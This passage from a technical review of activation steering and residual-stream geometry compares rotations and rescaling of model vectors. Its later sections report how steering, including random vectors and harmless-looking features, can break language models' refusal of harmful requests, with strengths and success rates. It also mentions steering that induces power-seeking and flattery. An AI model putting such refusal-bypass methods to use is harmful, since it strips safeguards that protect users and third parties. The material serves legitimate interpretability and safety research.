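The loss result was similar in OPT-1.3B, an older model from Meta that also uses LayerNorm, with a ratio of 32.7 at a distance of 2. The attention result differed, because repairing attention helped more against scaling than against rotation. A structural difference described in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) might contribute. OPT adds the output of attention to the stream before the MLP reads it, whereas Pythia runs the two in parallel. A repaired attention output therefore reaches the MLP of the same layer in OPT, but only later layers in Pythia. Vardhan and Teja didn't test this explanation, but they found the same pattern in an instruction-tuned version of OPT.

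Even the loss result reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, a small open model with RMSNorm. At a distance of 2, scaling did about five times as much damage as rotation (the ratio was 0.2). Vardhan and Teja suggest the type of normalisation is the likely cause, and limit their main conclusions to Pythia and similar models.

### Could vector length explain TinyLlama?

A distance of 2 is about a tenth of the length of a typical vector in the middle of Pythia-410M. It could be a very different fraction in TinyLlama, for which the paper gives no norms. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared three larger models with 4,096 entries per vector. At matched depths, the average norms in GPT-J 6B and Pythia 6.9B were 4.8 to 20.1 times those in Llama 3.1 8B. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) found even larger differences between small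 models:

| Model | Mean norm | A distance of 2 as a share of the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1B | 6,420 | 0.03% |
| Qwen-1.7B | 567 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 137 | 1.5% |
| LLaMA-1B | 13 | 15% |

Some of the variation in these studies comes from the choice of layers and tokens, but *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) also found large differences between models at the same point, just before the final normalisation. The root mean square of the vector entries was 22.0 in GPT-2, 8.9 in Qwen2.5 and 0.70 in Llama 3.2. Moving a vector by the same absolute distance is therefore not a comparable disturbance across models.

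If TinyLlama's norms were smaller than those of Pythia-410M by the same factors that Kumar and colleagues found, a typical vector would have a length between about 1 and 4. At length 4, a distance of 2 would mean multiplying the vector by 0.5 or 1.5, or turning it by 29 degrees. At length 1, it would mean multiplying the vector by 3 or −1, or turning it by 180 degrees, which is the same as multiplying by −1. For vectors shorter than 1, no rotation could move them that far. An experiment in this range would not cleanly separate length from direction.

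TinyLlama's shorter vectors make the comparison with Pythia-410M unreliable, but they don't fully explain TinyLlama's ratio of 0.2. In Pythia-410M, rotation and length changes became closer in harm as the distance approached the length of the vectors, and rotation was still 1.4 times as harmful at the largest distance. Extrapolating from this suggests that a model with short vectors should have a ratio near 1. A ratio of 0.2 would need some further cause, such as reversed vectors, errors in handling distances that no rotation can cover, or a real difference in how TinyLlama uses length.

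RMSNorm is not a convincing explanation either. It discards overall scale just as LayerNorm does, so there is no obvious reason it should make scaling more harmful. Other models with RMSNorm also show the opposite pattern. Guda compared scrambling with shrinking in ten instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The experiment preserved the vector's components along the predicted token's direction and the few directions along which prompts differed most, and changed the large remainder. Scrambling the remainder's coordinates while keeping its length fixed changed the next-token probabilities by 2.846 nats of KL divergence on average, compared with only 0.047 for halving its length.

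Scrambling the remainder moved it about 2.8 times as far as halving it did. A scrambled vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original, so scrambling moves the remainder by about 1.41 times its length, while halving moves it by 0.5 times its length. If the effect grew with the square of the distance, this would explain a factor of about 8 of the observed 60, leaving direction ahead by a factor of about 7. This estimate is rough, but it would be hard to reconcile with a fivefold advantage for length.

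The results were similar when the models generated text. With greedy decoding on 84 varied prompts, 6.1 per cent of outputs stayed identical after scrambling, compared with 38.8 per cent after halving, and scrambling was more disruptive in all ten models. Most of the altered outputs were still coherent. Even a large change of direction usually led to another reasonable answer, and only 2.5 per cent of outputs after scrambling were complete failures.

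Two further experiments suggest that models with RMSNorm tolerate some changes of scale well. *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026) halved the weights of one middle layer, which weakens its writes. The next block's normalised input still had a cosine of at least 0.98 with the original, a turn of at most about 11 degrees. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) rotated the last vector of a prompt towards a direction associated with solving the task. Turning it further raised accuracy from 54 to 85 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 56 to 86 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Scaling the target to between half and four times its norm kept accuracy between 83 and 87 per cent. These interventions came late in the network, at layer 29 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen, so few writes remained in which the norm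 could matter. The result is therefore weaker evidence about middle layers.

A fairer comparison would use a distance proportional to each vector's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales its interventions this way because a fixed size would be negligible in some places and overwhelming in others. With δ = r‖h‖, the formulas become α = 1 ± r and θ = arccos(1 − r²/2), so neither depends on the norm. Testing the role of normalisation would also require two models that differ only in their normalisation, whereas TinyLlama and Pythia differ in many other ways, including their training data.

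Proportional distances would also treat the tokens within a sentence more evenly. In Pythia-410M, the first token's vector is up to 42.1 times as long as the others, according to *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026). The peak is at layer 9, one of the layers that Vardhan and Teja perturbed. If the other vectors there have norm 20, a distance of 5 turns the first token's vector by about a third of a degree. Their experiments therefore left the first token, which usually serves as an attention sink, almost undisturbed.

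### Changing direction at a fixed norm

Holding the norm constant lets researchers test which directions matter. They use the rotation formula above, but instead of choosing v at random, they take a direction of interest and remove its component along h. If the model responds more to one direction than to another at the same angle, a change in length can't explain the difference.

Early work in 2024 found that small changes to a vector often have almost no effect. In GPT-2, turning a vector from real text by a small angle hardly changed the later layers, but beyond a certain angle the response rose steeply. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) described the same behaviour in terms of stable regions, within which the model's output is insensitive to small changes. At the boundary of a region, the output becomes highly sensitive.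 The regions form during training and become sharper with more training and in larger models. They appear to be much larger than the polytopes of earlier research, which are the pieces of a network's input space within which it computes a single linear function.

In 2026, researchers tested whether vectors in Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B leave the plateau sooner when turned towards some directions than others. To find meaningful directions, which they call contrastive directions, they subtracted the average vector for thirty prompts of one kind from the average for thirty matched prompts of another. The directions ran from English to Mandarin, from Python to Haskell and from male to female. The researchers then turned the last token's vector in new prompts towards each direction, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last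 layer moved.

The contrastive directions produced a strong response at much smaller angles than random directions did. In Qwen, turning the vector by about 20 degrees towards Mandarin made about 80 per cent of the output tokens Mandarin. The random directions were differences between vectors from unrelated prompts, so they favoured the directions in which real vectors vary most and were a stricter comparison than directions chosen uniformly. The result also held when the researchers added a vector without correcting the norm, so the fixed norm wasn't responsible for it.

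*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) extended these experiments to test a theory about why plateaus exist. Models are thought to represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The concepts' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active concept produces a little interference along the others. A model that corrects this interference should ignore small components along many directions but respond to a large component along one.

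To test this, the researchers turned vectors towards mixtures of two directions. Let A and B be how far the vector must move along each direction alone before the response passes a set threshold. For a mixture that moves it by a along one and b along the other, they fitted the boundary

(a/A)ⁿ + (b/B)ⁿ = 1

If n is 2, an even mixture crosses the threshold when each part reaches 71 per cent of the distance it would need alone, and the model doesn't favour either pure direction over mixtures of the two. If n is larger, each part has to go further, so the model responds more readily to the pure directions. The average exponents in Gemma 2-9B were:

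| Type of direction | Average n |
|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 |
| Chosen for a large effect on later layers | 2.21 |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.05 |
| Greatest variance | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to describe a model's vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large set. The contrastive result held in six model families, but it is modest. With n at 2.42, each part of an even mixture has to reach 75 per cent of its separate distance instead of 71 per cent.

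The exponent is relative to each direction's own threshold, so it does not measure overall sensitivity. This may explain why sparse autoencoder directions have an exponent above 2 even though, in the earlier comparison, they needed about as large an angle as random directions. The paper also considers explanations for plateaus other than error correction. For example, real vectors might lie on a curved surface, and the model might move slightly displaced vectors back to it without treating individual concept directions specially.

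### Why random rotations can mislead

Vardhan and Teja used random rotations and list this among their limitations. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any particular concept's direction, with a typical cosine of 1/√1024, or about 0.03. A random movement of length 5 therefore shifts the vector by only about 0.16 along that concept's direction. Rotating the vector the same distance towards a concept direction perpendicular to it shifts it by almost 5 along that direction, about thirty times as far. Random rotations can therefore greatly underestimate how much a deliberate rotation of the same size would change a particular behaviour.

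Averaging over random directions also hides effects that depend on the sign. For a small movement δ along a unit vector v, the change in loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ δ(g · v) + ½δ²(vᵀHv)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. If v and −v are equally likely, the first term averages to zero, leaving only the average curvature of the loss over all directions perpendicular to h. If v is a chosen direction, the first term remains and can be large.

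This formula also shows that the comparison between rotation and scaling is uneven. In Pythia-410M, random rotation averages over 1,023 directions, while scaling always moves along the single direction ĥ, where normalisation removes much of the immediate effect. The experiment shows that moving along ĥ raises the loss less than moving along the other directions does on average. It doesn't measure how much those other directions differ from one another, but the plateau experiments suggest that they differ a great deal.

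Random rotations can also overstate damage to general ability. They disturb many features slightly, and with enough noise the model's language breaks down even though no particular concept has changed much. A rotation towards Mandarin can be larger and still leave the model writing in a recognisable language. *Many Are My Names* (2026) illustrates the difference by steering a model with added vectors instead of rotations. It compared directions from sparse autoencoders with random directions of comparable size, at three layers. Between 69 and 85 per cent of the random directions had no distinct, consistent effect, compared with 21 to 26 per cent of the autoencoder directions. Some random directions changed the tone of the text, but none produced the effects associated with the model's assistant persona.

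Differences between the experiments could explain why the plateau results appear to conflict with those from Pythia, where even rotations of 2.9 degrees raised the loss by 0.37. Vardhan and Teja rotated every token's vector in eight successive layers, for a total turn of about 8 degrees. The plateau experiments usually rotated one token's vector once, early in the network, so most of the layers could still correct the disturbance. Pythia-410M is also a small model, and Janiak and colleagues found that stable regions are less distinct in smaller models. No experiment has yet compared random and contrastive rotations with scaling in the same model, at the same layers and at distances proportional to the norm.

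## Steering by addition and by rotation

Activation steering moves a model's vectors towards a chosen direction while the model runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, more cheerful or less toxic. The usual method adds the same vector at every token position, which changes both the direction and the norm of the model's vectors. Several newer methods rotate the model's vectors instead, which keeps their norm.

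### Building a steering vector

A steering vector usually comes from two sets of examples, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Researchers run both sets through the model, record the vectors at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

The subtraction removes whatever the two sets share, such as a common format. Dividing v by its norm gives the unit direction s.

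Procedures differ in which vectors they average. Aparin and Gaintseva averaged the vectors of the last prompt token over 256 pairs of examples for each concept. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) averaged over all the tokens of 500 generated texts per set. Its negative examples either expressed the opposite concept or were texts the model generated from an empty prompt.

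A larger gap between the two sets doesn't guarantee better steering. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from personality traits to impersonations of public figures. The size of the gap was effectively uncorrelated with the strength of the resulting behaviour (−0.045). Using more examples shrank the gap but improved steering, and allowed larger coefficients before output quality collapsed.

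### What addition does to angle and norm

Additive steering replaces a stream vector h with

y = h + α·s

where α is the steering coefficient. Let r be the norm of h and c its concept score, the cosine between h and s. The new norm and the new score are

‖y‖ = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

new score = (rc + α)/‖y‖

Both depend on r and c, so the same coefficient affects each token differently. For example, α = 5 has these effects on three tokens:

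| Norm before | Score before | Norm after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 0.52 |
| 20 | −0.3 | 19.1 | −0.05 |

The token with norm 10 ends up much closer to the concept than the token with norm 20 and the same starting score. The token that started with a negative score gets shorter, because the addition mostly cancels its existing component along the concept direction.

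Bas and Novak tested coefficients from 1 to 20 and had GPT-4.1 rate the answers. As the coefficient rose, the target behaviour strengthened, peaked at a low or moderate value and then weakened, while coherence fell steadily. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 out of 100, compared with about 88 when they prompted the model to adopt the behaviour instead. Steering was about as good as prompting at producing personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), which requires knowledge as well as a disposition. It was especially effective at making the model hallucinate, seek power and flatter.

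### A theory of steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why the effect of a coefficient can rise and then fall, using a simplified model in which every context has a vector h and the logits are W·h, with no further layers and no normalisation. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains tokens from only one concept. They assume perfect training, so the model's probabilities match those in its data.

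Under these assumptions, each token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant shared by all tokens. Adding α·v therefore raises the logit of token z by α·M(z), apart from another shared constant, where

M(z) = (average of log p(z) over positive contexts) − (average of log p(z) over negative contexts)

The steered probabilities are then

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(α·M(z)) / Z(α)

where Z(α) makes them sum to one. If we differentiate the logarithm of p_α(z) with respect to α, we get M(z) minus the current average of M. Steering raises that average by moving probability towards tokens with a high M. A token's probability therefore rises while its M is above the average and falls once the average has overtaken it. Take three tokens with M equal to 2, 1 and 0:

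| α | M = 2 | M = 1 | M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The token with M = 1 gains probability at first and then loses it to the token with M = 2. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of nearly every token follows such a "bump", and that tokens belonging to the target concept peak later than others. The total probability of the target concept only rises, along an S-shaped curve.

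For small α, the added loss is approximately

½·α²·Var(M)

where the variance is taken over the model's own predictions and averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because the perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Halving a small coefficient therefore cuts the added loss to a quarter, but it cuts the gain in the concept's probability only to about a half. In this simplified model, weak steering is cheap relative to its effect.

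A real transformer behaves differently at high strength, because normalisation limits the size of what later layers add, however large α becomes. The term α·v eventually outweighs everything else, and the final logits approach those of the normalised steering vector alone. The model then makes the same prediction for every prompt, and its loss stops rising.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues checked these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts. Loss on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped near α = 0 and levelled off at large values. After steering towards "joy" at α = 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness" and "ecstatic". The share of answers that expressed a concept, as judged by Gemma 3 12B, mostly followed the S-shaped curve. Where it didn't, punctuation sometimes became the most likely token and the text degenerated.

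Such breakdowns probably explain why Bas and Novak saw the behaviour weaken at high coefficients, even though the concept's probability should keep rising under the theory. For example, a model that assigns most of its probability to a few words related to piracy doesn't talk like a pirate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the coefficient at which the output degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the added loss within a fixed limit.

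### Rotation and the case for direction

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that steering should change only direction. Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 all apply RMSNorm before each sublayer, which discards the norm, and norms grow with depth, so an additive coefficient that suits one layer may not suit another. Their method rotates vectors within a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is the concept's direction. The other, b₂, comes from the main way in which that direction varies across layers. If p is the part of h that lies in the plane, the steered vector is

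h′ = h − p + ‖p‖·(cos θ·b₁ + sin θ·b₂)

The formula replaces p with another vector of the same length in the same plane, so the norm of h stays the same.

The angle θ is a position within the plane, and it can differ greatly from the angle by which the whole vector turns. If the part of h in the plane is a fifth as long as h, reversing that part turns h by only about 23 degrees. Vu and Nguyen also show that, at a fixed norm, addition and directional ablation are rotations in the plane that contains h and the concept's direction. Addition turns the vector by less than 180 degrees, and ablation always leaves it at 90 degrees to the concept's direction.

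They apply the rotation to the output of each normalisation step, just before attention or the MLP. The vector isn't normalised again before it enters the sublayer, so a change in its length would carry through. Doubling the input to attention at every position, for example, would double both the queries and the keys, and so roughly quadruple the scores in a typical design. This is a clear reason to preserve the norm there, but it doesn't apply to steering the residual stream, which the model normalises before each sublayer.

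Moving θ around the circle took six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from refusing harmful requests to answering them and back. Gemma-2-9B's behavior changed least. The two 3B models produced incoherent text over a wide range of angles, even though the rotation did not change the norm. A variant that rotates only vectors already pointing towards the concept was more stable.

You, Deng and Chen (2026), in *Spherical Steering*, rotate the whole vector directly towards s. If θ is now the angle between h and s, and t is the fraction of that angle to cover, the result is

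h′ = ‖h‖·( sin((1 − t)θ)·ĥ + sin(tθ)·s ) / sin θ

They steer towards truthfulness and choose t separately for each token. t is zero unless the vector points far enough towards the untruthful side, and it increases with the misalignment. The table gives their results on TruthfulQA. The multiple-choice figure is the average of three scores, and the last column is the product of the rates of truthful and informative free-form answers.

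| Model | Method | Multiple choice | Truthful × informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No steering | 38.2% | 48.2% |
| | Addition | 40.5% | 49.7% |
| | Spherical | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No steering | 39.2% | 74.4% |
| | Addition | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| | Spherical | 51.6% | 77.8% |

You et al. credit the improvement to keeping the norm, but it could come from their method's selectivity. The method varies its strength from token to token and leaves many tokens unchanged, whereas the additive baseline treats every token the same way. They also say that addition consistently harms free-form answers, which is true of Qwen in this table but not of Llama.

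*Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) restricts rotation to layers where the average vectors for harmful and harmless requests have projections of opposite sign onto the concept's direction. In eight models, perplexity under this method stayed below the paper's threshold at every angle, whereas perplexity under Angular Steering often exceeded it.

They attribute part of this success to norm preservation and claim to prove that Angular Steering's formula distorts norms. The proof is wrong, since the formula preserves the norm exactly, by the Pythagorean theorem. They show that the formula moves most vectors even when θ is zero, and conclude that the norms must change. But θ specifies a target position, so the vectors should move even at zero, and they can do so without changing length.

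An experiment that seems to support the claim has a related problem. Dang and Ngo applied Angular Steering's formula and their own to Qwen2.5-3B, at the same layers and with the same θ. The model gave harmful answers to none of the test prompts with Angular Steering's formula and to 84.6 per cent with theirs. But Angular Steering turns a vector *to* the angle θ, while their formula turns it *by* θ, so a vector that starts at 100 degrees ends at θ in one case and at θ + 100 degrees in the other. Because the final angles differ, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the norm.

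The evidence for steering only selected layers is better. Their own rotation had a success rate of 84.6 per cent at the selected layers and 54.8 per cent at all layers. But they had picked the angle that worked best for the selected layers, so the comparison favours selecting layers.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) made a more direct comparison between a norm-preserving rotation and a matched additive update for blocking harmful answers, and the rotation worked better. If the two updates had the same step length, this may be partly because the rotation turned the vector further. A straight step as long as a 45-degree arc, for example, turns the vector by only 38 degrees.

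### Six methods at the same angle

To separate the effects of angle and norm, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods in the seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in which they had measured norms, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Write the stream vector as

h = r·(c·s + √(1 − c²)·u)

where u is the unit direction of everything in h apart from its component along s. With a target score g, the methods are:

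| Method | Steered vector | Keeps the norm | Same score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | h + α·s, with one α for all tokens | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | The same, rescaled to norm r | Yes | No |
| Fixed rotation | h turned towards s by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + α·s, with α chosen for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | r·(g·s + √(1 − g²)·u) | Yes | Yes |
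| Spherical steering with norm factor k | k·r·(g·s + √(1 − g²)·u) | Only if k = 1 | Yes |

Spherical steering here means rotating each vector until its score reaches g. You et al. instead rotate each vector toward s by a fraction of the angle between them.

Matched addition reaches the target score if

α = r·( g·√(1 − c²)/√(1 − g²) − c )

Its effect on the norm follows from the part of the vector that addition leaves alone. Before steering, the part along u has length r·√(1 − c²). Let R be the norm after steering. The score is now g, so the same part has length R·√(1 − g²). Addition along s doesn't change this part, so the two lengths are equal:

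R·√(1 − g²) = r·√(1 − c²)

R/r = √( (1 − c²)/(1 − g²) )

Matched addition therefore multiplies the norm by √((1 − c²)/(1 − g²)). With a starting score of c = 0.1, the factor is 1.04 at g = 0.3, 1.15 at g = 0.5 and 1.39 at g = 0.7.

Spherical steering produces the same direction as matched addition without the extra length, so it has to shrink the component along u. At g = 0.7, that component keeps 72 per cent of its original length. Matched addition leaves it unchanged and uses a larger concept component instead.

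Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token position towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxicity, using the four datasets from their probing experiments. They measured success on each task, perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, and accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For methods without a per-token target, they adjusted the steering strength until the average score matched g.

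At low strength, spherical steering and matched addition performed alike. At high strength, spherical steering usually had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy, although the two methods produced the same direction for each token. Average task scores remained comparable, though results varied more between models and datasets.

The norm factor isolates this effect, because changing k alters nothing except length. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's.

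| Target score g | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At g = 0.7, raising k from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and k = 1.2 was the best value in all 70 test folds. Task scores varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four values of k. In Llama-3.1-70B, the perplexity multiple was higher but fell in the same order, from 453 to 282.

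These gains are largest where steering is least useful. A model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is still badly damaged. With the norm kept, task scores rose by 6.0 points at g = 0.3, 6.7 at g = 0.5 and only 3.5 at g = 0.7. Raising g from 0.3 to 0.5 added less than one point but multiplied perplexity by nearly five. At g = 0.3, the choice of norm hardly mattered.

Renormalising after ordinary addition made little difference to task scores or perplexity. Fixed rotation also keeps the norm, but at high strength it raised perplexity far more than renormalised addition did. Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that, for these methods, the spread of scores across tokens matters more than preserving the norm.

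The first token may account for some of this gap. Suppose its vector is 20 times as long as the others and every vector starts with a score of 0.1. An addition that raises an ordinary token's score to 0.7 turns that token's vector by about 39 degrees, but the same addition turns the first token's vector by only 2 or 3 degrees. A fixed rotation turns both by 39 degrees and could disrupt the attention sink. Repeating the comparison without steering the first token would test this.

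The direction of the rest of the vector also affects perplexity. Aparin and Gaintseva turned u by 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees, while keeping the norm and the concept score fixed. Perplexity rose by a further 22 or 23 per cent on average, and by 32 to 43 per cent when they turned u towards the directions in which vectors vary most.

This supports the idea behind COAST, a method that keeps the norm and sets the score but allows u to change. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), it chooses the unit vector x that minimises

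(x − ĥ)ᵀ Σ (x − ĥ)

among those with the required score. The matrix Σ, which researchers estimate from ordinary activations, makes changes along heavily used directions more costly. If Σ weighted all directions equally, COAST would be the same as spherical steering.

### Why a longer vector might do less damage

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a vector's norm determines how much information it can represent. On their account, strong steering at a fixed norm uses much of that capacity for the concept and leaves too little for everything else, while a longer vector can represent both.

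This can't describe the next sublayer's input in a pre-norm model, because normalisation removes the effect of k. At g = 0.7, the part along u makes up 0.71 of that input's length whether k is 1.0 or 1.2, so the sublayer receives the same amount of information about the rest of the text in both cases.

The difference must instead come from the relative weight of later writes. Multiplying the norm by k = 1.2 has the same effect as leaving the norm unchanged and dividing every later write by 1.2.

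Aparin and Gaintseva didn't measure the sublayers' writes, so we can only infer how weaker writes reduce perplexity. One possible explanation is the ratio of new content to old. Spherical steering shrinks the existing content along u, but later sublayers still write at their usual size, so the new content is larger relative to the old than it was in training. Matched addition avoids this by leaving the old content at its original length. If this ratio were all that mattered, the best k would equal the factor by which matched addition lengthens the vector.

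The results fit this only roughly. With a starting score near 0.1, the best k should be 1.0 at g = 0.1 and well above 1.2 at g = 0.7, and the table matches both. At g = 0.5, the best k should be at most 1.155, whatever the starting score. But perplexity fell by about 10 per cent between k = 1.1 and k = 1.2, which suggests the best k is higher. The steered input may also cause later sublayers to write misleading content, in which case weakening their writes would help further.

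Neither explanation accounts for the result with ordinary addition. For the average score to be 0.7, most vectors should have to grow about as much as in matched addition, so removing that growth should raise perplexity in ordinary addition too. But removing it made little difference, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Extra length must also stop helping at some point. As k grows, writes from later layers have less and less effect, as in the large-α limit of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. Eventually the model would predict the next token from the steered layer alone, without using the last quarter of the network.

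Dividing only the attention writes or only the MLP writes by 1.2 would show which of them cause the damage. Steering at different depths would also help narrow down the cause, because the norm factor should matter less when fewer writes follow. Aparin and Gaintseva steered at only one depth in each model.

### Reporting a steering strength

The strength of an intervention depends on the coefficient, the length of the steering vector and the length of the stream, so readers can't judge it from the coefficient alone. Some researchers scale the steering vector to length one and others don't. At the average norms given earlier for LLaMA-1B and Gemma-1B, adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 would turn the stream by 21 degrees in LLaMA-1B and by less than 0.05 degrees in Gemma-1B. Aparin and Gaintseva had to search a much wider range of coefficients for Gemma than for the other models.

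A better measure is the length of the added vector as a fraction of the token's own norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* uses the formula

y = h + a·‖h‖·s

and tests values of a from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The resulting score and norm ratio then depend only on a and c:

new score = (c + a)/√(1 + 2ac + a²)

‖y‖/‖h‖ = √(1 + 2ac + a²)

For a token that starts at c = 0.1, setting a = 0.5 raises the score to 0.52 and lengthens the vector by 16 per cent. Setting a = 1 raises the score to 0.74 and lengthens the vector by 48 per cent. These formulas convert an additive strength into an angle and a norm, which Aparin and Gaintseva recommend controlling separately.

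Angles also need a definition, because the same number of degrees can describe very different interventions. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) compares methods by sweeping a common angle from 0 to 180 degrees. For spherical methods, this is the final angle between the whole vector and the concept's direction, but for Angular Steering it is the position within the plane. Reporting the concept score of the whole vector before and after steering avoids this ambiguity.

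Scores can vary widely between tokens, so a report should give their spread as well as their average. It is just as important to report the ratio of the new norm to the old one for each token, with the first token listed separately. The report should also state the layer, the positions steered, and whether the change applies to the residual stream or to the normalised input of a sublayer.

Even concept scores aren't fully comparable between layers, because the scores of ordinary text vary by layer. At one layer, 0.3 might be a normal score for text that expresses the concept, while at another it might be far outside the usual range. Reporting the average scores of the positive and negative examples without steering would show how far steering moved the vectors beyond what the model normally produces.

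## Steering's side effects on refusal

Steering a model towards one concept can unintentionally change other behaviour. In the best-studied case, refusal, steered models sometimes answer harmful requests that they would normally decline, even when the steering vector has no obvious connection with safety. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that random vectors can have this effect too.

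### Random vectors and harmless features

They tested open models from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. At one layer they added a vector α·v to every token of the prompt and the answer, except special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. The direction v was random and had length one. They set the strength to

α = c·μ

where μ is the average norm of the model's vectors at that layer, so a given c means roughly the same thing in different models and layers. They steered a third, half or two thirds of the way through the network.

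The harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, which has 100 of them in ten categories. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged each answer safe or unsafe, with instructions to count incoherent or repetitive answers as safe. In a human check of 100 answers that the judge had labeled unsafe, 94 were unsafe. The check covered only answers with that label, so it doesn't measure how many harmful answers the judge missed.

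The first version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reported that random steering raised compliance from 0 per cent to between 2 and 27 per cent. The 2026 conference version gives 1 to 13 per cent. Weaker steering is the most likely reason for the drop. The first version's main tests used a steering strength of c = 2 for Llama-3-8B and c = 1.5 for Qwen2.5-7B, and found compliance of 17 and 10 per cent respectively. For the revision, Korznikov and colleagues chose strengths that barely reduced accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Some of the new tests used c = 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B and c = 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B. The layer and the Llama version also changed, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of strength.

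A random vector is almost at right angles to the stream, so c determines what happens to a token of average norm:

| c | Turn | New norm ÷ old norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 |
| 0.75 | 37° | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 56° | 1.80 |
| 2 | 63° | 2.24 |

At c = 2, the added vector is twice as long as the vector the model had built up to that point, and the extra length cuts the weight of later additions by more than half. The model's answers are often incoherent as a result, which explains why compliance rises with c and then falls. On a single request in the first version, compliance peaked at 4 per cent at c = 1 in Falcon3-7B, while Llama-3-8B reached 8 per cent only at c = 2.

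Steering Llama-3-8B was most effective near the middle of the network and much less effective in late layers. Longer vectors in late layers can't explain the drop, because α grows with the layer's average norm.

Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that each ideally represent one recognisable concept. In the first version of the paper, features produced 2 to 4 percentage points more compliance than random vectors on one request. In the revised version, they describe the two as comparable. According to the revised text, 353 of the 1,000 features broke refusal on at least five of the 100 requests, compared with 387 of 1,000 random vectors in the same model. A figure caption still gives the first version's count of 668 features.

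The features most effective at breaking refusal represented harmless concepts such as "brand identity", and the strongest one broke it on 35 requests. A feature that worked on one request usually failed on others, so developers can't simply list the dangerous features.

### General damage or a component that opposes refusal

A large displacement might damage the model's abilities in general, including its ability to refuse. Or the vector might contain a small component that happens to oppose refusal, in which case most of the vector's length is irrelevant to the drop in refusal.

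Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, offer a simple model of the second possibility. Suppose that a model refuses when w·h is large enough, where w is a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Adding α·v changes this quantity by α(w·v), which can push a harmful request below the threshold. Their formula leaves out normalisation, but it is easy to include. Let s be the cosine between h and w, let q be the cosine between v and w, and let k be the length of the added vector as a fraction of the norm of h. If the added vector is at right angles to h, then

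new score = (s + kq) / √(1 + k²)

The term kq is the component that supports or opposes refusal. The denominator is a form of general damage, because it shrinks every component of h in the same proportion. With a starting score of 0.3:

| Added vector | k | q | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to refusal | 0.75 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Unrelated to refusal | 2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Partly opposed to refusal | 0.25 | −0.3 | 0.22 |
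| Partly opposed to refusal | 0.75 | −0.3 | 0.06 |

A vector partly opposed to refusal lowers the score slightly more than an unrelated vector three times as long.

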